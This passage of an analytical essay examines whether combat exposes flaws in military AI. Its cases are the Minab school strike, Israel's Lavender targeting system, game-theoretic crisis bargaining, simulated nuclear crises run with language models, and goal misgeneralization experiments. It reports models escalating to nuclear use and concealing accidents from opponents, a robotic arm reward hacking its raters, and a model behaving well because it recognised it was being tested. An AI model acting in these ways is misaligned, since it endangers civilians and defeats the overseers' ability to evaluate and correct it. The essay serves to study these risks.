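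In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring part of the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported this. It was still a proposal when ProPublica described it that August. Congress and officers had pressed for the restoration after American strikes killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran.

The Pentagon has used AI for some of this work. The Intercept describes an assistant that helps military staff analyse data on civilians in a combat area. In an army exercise, it reportedly cut assessment time by 97 per cent. The Center also used Maven to get a fuller picture of where civilians are, which one official called a "better layer of protection". Faster assessments could save lives if commanders would otherwise have skipped them. They could also repeat an old error more quickly, since the assistant depends on the data people give it.

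### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Defense One reported that it killed more than 100 children, Newsweek about 120 children, and The Intercept more than 150 people, most of them children. These figures may all be correct, since only The Intercept's includes adults.

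Early accounts of the military's investigation blamed outdated American intelligence. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials also blamed unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Hegseth told Congress that the United States does not target civilians.

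Nobody outside the investigation can yet say what part AI played in the strike. The US company Palantir's Maven software helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

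Even if Palantir is right about its software, AI could still have contributed to the mistake. A program can work as designed and, because a record is old, pass a school to an officer as a military target. At more than 1,000 targets a day, the officer may have little time to check how old the record is. People using paper files might also have made the same mistake.

The staff cuts may not have contributed to the strike. Eleven senators linked it to the dismantling of the civilian-harm programme, whose staff were supposed to catch this kind of error, but no published evidence shows that a full team would have examined this target. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully funded centre.

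Whatever caused the failure, Iranian forces didn't have to plant false data or disguise a building, because the information was already out of date. Iran could use the outrage afterwards, but an opponent can benefit from a mistake without helping to reveal its cause. Of the four conditions for correcting a failure, the clearest problem here is the last, which requires the army to notice the failure and trace it in time.

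The world noticed Minab because so many children died in one place, but smaller errors are easier to miss. In May, Cooper said that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, and that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. The abandoned database would have given the military a standard way to record such incidents. Without those records, engineers can't learn which targets their software got wrong.

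The harm to the United States so far has been mainly political. Senators questioned Hegseth and Cooper, and the Minab strike drew criticism around the world. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force restricted when crews could fire. No comparable restriction on AI-assisted targeting is known to have followed the Minab strike.

### Lavender and errors an army accepts

An army may also know its system's error rate and accept it. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described such a case in *Lavender*, a +972 Magazine article based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that an AI system called Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. One officer said the number depended on the threshold the army set for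 counting someone as a Hamas operative.

The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. It then approved the system for wide use. If the sample was representative, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to the armed groups. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

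They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army would accept killing up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because it didn't want to spend expensive ones on people it considered unimportant. As in the threshold example, using cheap weapons removed one of the few selfish reasons to be careful.

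The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm before each strike. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

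If the officers are right, the limits on bystander deaths mattered more than the software's mistakes. Suppose the army carried out ten strikes on junior militants, one of them on a man Lavender had wrongly marked, and each strike killed 15 bystanders, for a total of 150. A perfect system would have prevented one strike, saving the wrongly marked man and 15 bystanders, but the other 135 would still have died. Real strikes often killed fewer people than the limit allowed, but the proportion would be the same.

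Better feedback would not have corrected this, because according to the officers, the army had measured the error rate and chosen the limits itself. Even if Hamas had published the name of every person Lavender wrongly marked, the army would have learned nothing about the error rate that it hadn't already accepted. It would change its system only if the resulting deaths did it more harm.

### When the enemy uses civilian deaths

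Opponents try to make civilian deaths damage the army that causes them. They publicise the deaths and sometimes arrange for more. If this hurts the army enough, civilian harm becomes a failure the enemy can exploit like any other, which gives the army a reason to correct it.

Lyall describes a tactic that meets all four conditions. Insurgents attack soldiers from an area they don't yet control, hoping the army will retaliate against everyone who lives there. If it does, frightened or angry residents turn to the insurgents for protection. The insurgents have triggered the failure and gained from it, the army has lost support, and a competent commander can see what happened.

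American policy in Afghanistan shows that an army can learn that killing civilians hurts its own war effort. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, told the Senate in January 2009 that the Taliban mingled with civilians and used them as barriers, but that when American forces attacked anyway, "we play right into their hands". That year the United States tightened its rules on the use of force, partly because officials feared that civilian deaths would make local people less willing to cooperate, as Shaver and Shapiro note. The same concern lay behind the 2022 programme. Fighting did eventually lead to more protection for civilians, but only after many years, and Hegseth discarded much of it within months.

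Propaganda about civilian deaths may put less pressure on an army than its commanders fear. Condra and colleagues found that violence increased in the district where the casualties occurred, but they found no sign of an increase elsewhere. If news of the deaths had helped the Taliban recruit across Afghanistan, violence should have risen in distant places too. The study measured only violence inside Afghanistan, so it would have missed any effect on voters in allied countries or on governments deciding whether to send troops.

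Publicity also draws attention to some deaths more than others. Air strikes were notorious in Afghanistan, but they accounted for only about 6 per cent of the civilian casualties the international force caused. Road accidents accounted for over 16 per cent of the casualties among women and children. An army that responded only to bad publicity would try to make its air strikes safer but neglect road accidents. It might likewise correct the kind of AI error that destroys a school but overlook an AI system that kills the wrong people one at a time.

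Placing fighters among civilians can put a careful army at a disadvantage, because the tactic works best against an army that holds its fire when civilians are near and gives little protection against one that shoots anyway. Israel's military accuses Hamas of using civilians as shields. An army facing this tactic can look for better ways to hit fighters without hitting the civilians around them, such as smaller weapons, longer observation or more accurate software. Or it can accept more civilian deaths, as in Kwik's example of the faked civilians.

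The side that hides among civilians also risks losing their support. In Iraq, insurgents lost support when their own attacks killed bystanders, and Lyall thinks some Chechen villagers blamed the rebels for drawing Russian fire. The Taliban seem to have recognised the danger. In their 2009 rulebook, quoted by Condra and Shapiro, they told fighters to take "the utmost steps" to avoid killing civilians in suicide attacks.

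## Does a crisis punish or reward AI that escalates?

A state ought to have a strong reason to correct AI that turns a crisis into a war, because the war would harm the state too, whereas software that mistakes civilians for fighters mostly harms other people. But most crises end without a war, and a state that looks ready to escalate may get what it wants from them. Its officials could then mistake the AI's dangerous tendency to escalate for good advice.

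The answer depends partly on how opponents treat a state that seems unable to back down, which game theory can help explain. It also depends on whether AI models tend to escalate. Researchers have studied this by putting large language models in simulated crises, but they disagree about what causes the escalation they see.

### The game of chicken

Theorists of nuclear strategy often compare a crisis to the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. The table shows invented payoffs for two states, A and B, facing the same choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

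| | B backs down | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A backs down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A holds firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can gain in such a contest by giving up its ability to back down. If B is sure that A will hold firm, B does best to back down, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. A driver could commit in the same way by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. But if both states commit, each loses 10, just as two drivers who both threw out their wheels would crash.

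Suppose A always follows an AI that never backs down, and B knows this. The fault in A's AI harms B, but B can't punish A for it without doing itself just as much harm. An enemy who discovers that a drone is vulnerable to jamming will jam it, whereas B's best response to discovering that A's AI never backs down is to give way. Unless B risks provoking the AI, A wins every crisis and has no reason to change anything.

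A's advantage disappears if B doesn't know about the AI, because B may then hold firm, expecting A to back down. The worst case is a tendency to escalate that neither government has noticed, because it raises the risk of war without frightening either side into a concession.

The table also suggests why states would rarely learn from disaster. If B holds firm with probability p, A's two choices are worth

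holding firm = (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

backing down = −p

so holding firm pays better whenever p is below 0.1. An AI that always holds firm therefore does well as long as fewer than one opponent in ten does the same. If every state held firm in exactly a tenth of its crises, none could do better by changing, and both sides would hold firm together in only one crisis in a hundred.

The more destructive war is, the fewer chances states have to learn from one. If each state lost 100 in a war instead of 10, the break-even point would fall to about 1 per cent, and both sides would hold firm in about one crisis in 10,000. A state whose AI never backed down would then have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten crises without a war, which would leave its officials with only victories to learn from.

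Real crises allow compromise, and leaders can only guess at each other's payoffs. A state that keeps losing may also build up its forces or adopt an equally stubborn AI. That would end A's run of victories by moving both states towards the worst outcome in the table.

### Automated nuclear threats

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader threatens to do things that might start a war rather than to start one on purpose.

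In the example, suppose A will eventually back down unless events run out of control, which happens with probability q. Holding firm is then worth 1 − 11q to B, and backing down is worth −1. B should back down if q is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If war is worth −100 to B, a risk of 2 per cent is enough to make backing down the better choice.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automated launch systems could make threats of nuclear war more credible. A computer would carry out such a threat even if the war would be irrational, unless someone had programmed it not to. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a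 bunker. Dead Hand was meant for retaliation, and Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own version for the same purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could instead use automation to protect territory it has conquered.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible or effective in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia made nuclear threats with or without automation. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation helped, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". People who answer a survey risk nothing by standing firm or giving in. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince other governments that the machine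 was on and that nobody could overrule it.

Full automation makes the threat credible, but it also makes the system dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and didn't pass the warning on. A fully automated system would have no one in Petrov's position. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore advise states not to build one, but they expect some may be tempted.

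The American and Chinese governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so AI may be more likely to affect a crisis by giving advice than by ordering a launch. Researchers have therefore begun to study how language models behave in crises.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

Early studies found that language models escalated readily. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 did so, in no predictable pattern. The same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional clash between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. Both models escalated more readily than the experts in the first of the game's two rounds. The models' decisions didn't change significantly even when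 the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths".

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

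On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The models read a description of each action but didn't see its numerical value. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

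The deadlines reversed the results. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. Its opponents learned to predict this restraint and exploited it. With a deadline, it typically escalated as far as the level of a threat to destroy cities. In one game over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

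No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Payne also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more escalatory one. Only the model that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an accident was unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing something slightly less extreme.

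### Two figures of 95 per cent

Payne reports that both sides used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side did so in every game. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) contains both 95 per cent figures and a statement that crossing the tactical nuclear threshold was "less common" than threatening to.

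That statement comes from the study itself, which gives lower rates of nuclear use for individual models: 86 per cent of games for Claude, 79 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. These rates are consistent with an overall rate of 95 per cent if often only one side used nuclear weapons. Even these rates may be too high, because Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats or preparations to attack cities. Some of the games counted may therefore have involved no nuclear strike.

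### How the rules rewarded escalation

The game's rules help explain why restraint lost. After each turn, the program gave territory to the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead won the game outright, and if the game reached a deadline, the side with more territory won. The change in territory was visible to the models after every turn, so they could infer which actions succeeded.

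Nuclear combat destroyed much of both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians or ruined cities. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Otherwise, a side could launch such a war and win.

Payne included one rule to restrain empty threats. A threat against cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until someone had taken an action at the level of nuclear use. This rule may have encouraged models to take such an action, since doing so gave later threats their full value.

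In the game of chicken, a state gains from holding firm only if its opponent backs down. In these simulated crises, it could gain even if its opponent also held firm. This mattered because opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model signalled, threatened or used nuclear force. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons against each other by the fourth turn, and one of them won on the seventh, whereas in chicken both would have lost. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Most governments would prefer that outcome, but the scoring treated it as a draw.

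The instructions also encouraged the models to escalate. One scenario described an imminent nuclear attack and included the line "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, the opponent wanted to overthrow the model's government. Both had deadlines, while the scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in world power. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been reacting to the stories as well as the time limits, as Payne acknowledges.

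Every contest between different models in Payne's tournament had a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which decisive victories were rare. The most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, and nuclear strikes usually stayed limited.

Payne's results still suggest how selection pressure could favor escalation. An army that used this game to choose an adviser for long crises would pick Claude and reject GPT-5.2 for its restraint. If developers trained a model to win the game, they would probably train it to escalate. The people who wrote the scoring rules would have created this pressure, even without an enemy.

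### Advice without a score

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice in a test with no opponent and no score. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, the company that developed Defense Llama. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a particular nuclear-armed state and could recommend that it not escalate, or that it threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

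The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers to the escalation prompts recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and almost all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

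Models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily an error, because some states do rely on early nuclear threats to deter stronger enemies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect than changing the country. It increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

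The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same answer in all five runs for 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

This inconsistency would make a dangerous tendency hard to notice. A staff officer who asked a question once might get a cautious answer and never learn that the same model would have recommended a nuclear threat on another try. An opponent who knew about the inconsistency might treat it as one of Schelling's threats that leave something to chance and make concessions, but if nobody knew, it would add risk without prompting concessions.

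Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether a rate of 8 or 23 per cent is high. Their multiple-choice format also left out mixed strategies. In a small check, they let models reject all the options and propose something else, and the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers.

### What causes the escalation

One explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first strikes. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while the doubts they express in private meetings never reach the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider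 of Stanford University, who worked on both 2024 studies, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, her team also suspects that the training data is a cause.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some indirect support. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the victim couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to write out its reasoning in English and 37 per cent if told to do so in Japanese, with the same English prompt. In the wider experiment, its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither.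 Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check this, and five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Developers usually train a model further using people's ratings of its answers, which may reduce its tendency to escalate. The only model in Rivera and colleagues' study without this training escalated the most. Payne thinks the same kind of training made GPT-5.2 restrained until it faced certain defeat, though only OpenAI could check this.

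League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest instead that models may escalate because of the goals researchers give them. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

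League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no assigned goals at first and didn't choose from a list of actions. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered. But the players wrote their own moves in all three versions, so the lack of a list can't explain why the third turned out so differently from the second.

GPT-5.2's results across studies also suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. The table's first row comes from Jensen and colleagues, the next two from Payne and the last from Touchent.

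| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| A request for advice, with no winner or loser | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| A long game without a deadline | 17 per cent of games |
| A game with a deadline | Every game |
| A game in which launching wins and nobody can retaliate | Every run in English |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and Payne's counts may include some threats. But the difference between less than 2 per cent and 100 per cent is too large to attribute to a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons.

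The set-up, too, can only be part of the explanation, because models behave differently under the same rules. In Touchent's game, when the two countries were level, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Most plausibly, a model's training determines how much pressure it takes to make it escalate, and the goal and scoring create that pressure.

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario, varying only whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a list. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. Finding that the goal caused the escalation would be only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals too. A president who asks an AI for help in a border dispute will probably want to settle it on favourable terms, which is close to the instruction that led Red and Blue to nuclear war.

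### What restraint costs

Instructions can restrain a model as well as make it escalate. Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. A more neutral instruction, to balance objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response, cut it by 28 per cent. Making the model's output moderately less random cut it by 38 per cent. The de-escalation prompt and the least random setting each reduced violent actions by more than 80 per cent.

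More deliberation can evidently make a model escalate more if it deliberates about how to win. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs, but in 93 per cent once the prompt also required it to write all its analysis in English.

A penalty for escalation may also restrain an AI. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO military representatives in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Its instructions included a penalty for the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The AI blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coast guard vessels and cut oil exports, but never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia thought it too measured. One said the real Russia treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the AI rarely did. The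 organisers didn't run the game without the penalty, so it's unclear whether the penalty made the AI cautious.

None of this shows that a restrained model can do well against an aggressive one. Elbaum and Panter gave every country in their game the same instructions, so they measured what happens when everyone becomes more restrained, which in chicken is the safe outcome where both sides back down. An army would want to know what happens if it restrains its own AI and its opponent doesn't. GPT-5.2's four defeats without a deadline come closest to answering that, but the rules of that game penalised restraint. A better test would match restrained models against aggressive ones under rules that also counted the harm done by a war, and would record both how often war broke out and what each side achieved.

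### From a model's answer to a commander's decision

None of these studies measured how a real commander responds to an AI's advice. In Payne's study, the models played the leaders. Jensen and colleagues collected recommendations that nobody had to act on. Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play the same game separately, and the officers in Wolfe's wargame faced the AI as an enemy. We therefore do not know how often a commander would accept a recommendation to escalate, or whether hearing it would make a milder form of escalation seem reasonable.

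An experienced officer might immediately dismiss an AI's proposal for a nuclear threat. But since models often give different answers to the same question, an officer who already wanted to escalate could keep asking until the AI agreed, and the record would then show that the AI had recommended it.

Military systems may also behave differently from the commercial models in these studies, as the Council on Foreign Relations objected. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers cannot check a model's advice against real decisions made in one.

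Evidence from a real crisis would be hard to interpret. If an AI recommended a severe threat and the opponent backed down, officials wouldn't know whether a milder threat would have worked or how close they had come to war. They could record the AI's advice and the alternatives they rejected, but the opponent would have the missing information, and a government that had nearly held firm would have little reason to admit it to a rival it might face again.

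## Would fighting expose an AI that has learned the wrong goal?

An officer who worries that a model escalates can give it the same crisis a hundred times and count the threats it recommends. A wrongly learned goal is harder to look for because it produced the right behaviour throughout training. Fighting might expose it, depending on when the learned goal and the intended one start to produce different actions, and on whether the army that owns the system loses anything when they do.

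### The coin at the end of the level

The idea of goal misgeneralization comes from experiments with simple computer games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) published the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and later adopted the name that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Most of these experiments used agents far smaller than today's language models, but they show clearly how a correct reward can teach a wrong goal.

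Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. In all 100,000 training levels, played over 200 million steps, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skill, but it used that skill to move right.

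The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going, all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

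An agent that has learned the wrong goal can also seem moderately good at pursuing the right one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, because the coin often lay in its path. A crude program that kept moving or jumping to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent. Someone who saw only the agent's score might conclude it was looking for coins and needed more practice.

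A little variety in training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level. The agent needed more variety in a maze, where it was a mouse looking for cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner. As Langosco and colleagues widened the area around that corner where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

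Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical test to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have, and how probable the path would be if the agent followed a fixed rule that reacted only to what was in front of it. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first probability is larger and its reward is low. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal lay behind a path to the wrong square, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. The calculation becomes impractical in large and complex settings, so an army couldn't use it on a planning model. The distinction still matters to an army because soldiers could mistake a drone that flies skilfully to the wrong place for a success, though they will notice one that wanders.

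### Goals that part during a battle

Suppose a drone's software has learned to maximise apparent hits, meaning video that looks like a destroyed vehicle. Against real vehicles, this goal leads to the same attacks as the intended one. Once the enemy puts out inflatable tanks that burst convincingly, the two goals lead to different targets, and the enemy has a strong reason to put out more. The army uses up its drones while real tanks keep arriving, and eventually someone inspects a wreck and finds a decoy. This fault therefore passes the four-part test for failures that an enemy corrects.

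CNAS describes a similar failure in a laboratory, where researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects using ratings from people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. This was reward hacking because the ratings were wrong, whereas the scoring in CoinRun was right. An enemy could exploit either kind of fault.

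The effect of the army's repair is less certain. Engineers who add burst decoys to the training data may teach the software to seek real tanks, or only to seek apparent hits on anything except that type of decoy. The CoinRun results favour the first outcome, since moving a few coins was enough to correct the software, while the maze results favour the second. Even in the second case, the enemy can try a different decoy, which gives the army another chance to discover the fault.

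### Goals that part after victory

Other wrong goals help an army win and cause trouble only when the fighting stops. Shah and colleagues built a game that shows how this could happen. An agent on a grid earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. Shields earn no points, so they're useful only while there are monsters.

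The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it in games of 200 steps. It often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games. Its reward had been correct throughout training, but an agent that valued shields for their own sake would also have done well in the short games, so training would have done little to discourage that goal.

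A system that guards a front line might similarly learn to fire at any vehicle that approaches, rather than to protect the troops behind it. During the war almost every approaching vehicle is hostile, but after a ceasefire the vehicles may be ambulances, farmers' trucks and buses bringing prisoners home. Or a planning system might learn to minimise attacks on its own side's soldiers. It would then recommend destroying the enemy's artillery during a battle, but emptying the villages along the supply road during an occupation.

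Victory can't distinguish such a goal from the intended one. Suppose a tenth of an army's planning systems have learned the wrong goal, and the army buys more of whatever wins. If both kinds win equally often, a tenth of the systems will still have the wrong goal at the end of the war, however many battles they fight. Now suppose the wrong goal gives a slight advantage because those systems never hold back, so that they win 52 per cent of engagements and the others 50 per cent. If the army divides each round of purchases in proportion to wins, the ratio of wrong to right goals grows by 4 per cent a round:

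ratio after 20 rounds = (0.1 / 0.9) × 1.04²⁰ ≈ 0.24

The share with the wrong goal would have almost doubled, to about 20 per cent. These numbers are invented. If restraint helped an army win, the share would fall instead.

Fighting would mostly fail to expose the flaw in CNAS's military example, a system that learns tactical success without regard for strategic stability or escalation. Each battle rewards tactical success, and a strike that wins without widening the war doesn't teach the system caution. Winning battles may conflict with avoiding escalation before the war ends, for instance if the best tactical target is a radar station that the enemy also relies on for nuclear warning. But additional battles without such a conflict wouldn't reveal the flaw, and the first mission that did might also widen the war.

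Combat could also improve an AI in ways that make a wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system in which one part predicts the results of each action and another scores them. An enemy punishes bad predictions in every battle, since they lead to ambushes and wasted attacks, but it punishes biased scoring only where the bias loses battles. Fighting may therefore improve the predictions and leave the bias in place.

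Shah and colleagues point out that some features of the world always stay the same throughout training, and that a learned goal may depend on them without anyone realising. Their examples include the absence of a major world war. For software that learns from combat, the unchanging feature could be the presence of war.

The fault might still come to light soon after a ceasefire. Governments, journalists and the former enemy all watch for violations, and they would notice immediately if a machine shot at an ambulance on the first day of peace. The former enemy might also send vehicles towards the line to provoke the machine. But by then the army would have bought and deployed the system in large numbers, and the shot might restart the war before anyone could correct the fault.

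### Behaviour that changes under test

Some AI systems may behave well in an army's trials because they recognise that they are being tested. The small vision models on drones presumably can't do this, but large language models sometimes can. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in Anthropic's evaluations. Those tests at first seemed to show no misalignment in the model, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on FAR.AI's website.

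Combat might lack the cues that reveal a trial, so an AI could misbehave there for the first time. This is a real advantage of war as a test, but the army might not learn from the misbehaviour. Engineers would probably try to find the cause by reproducing the incident in a laboratory, where the model might recognise that it was being tested again and behave perfectly.

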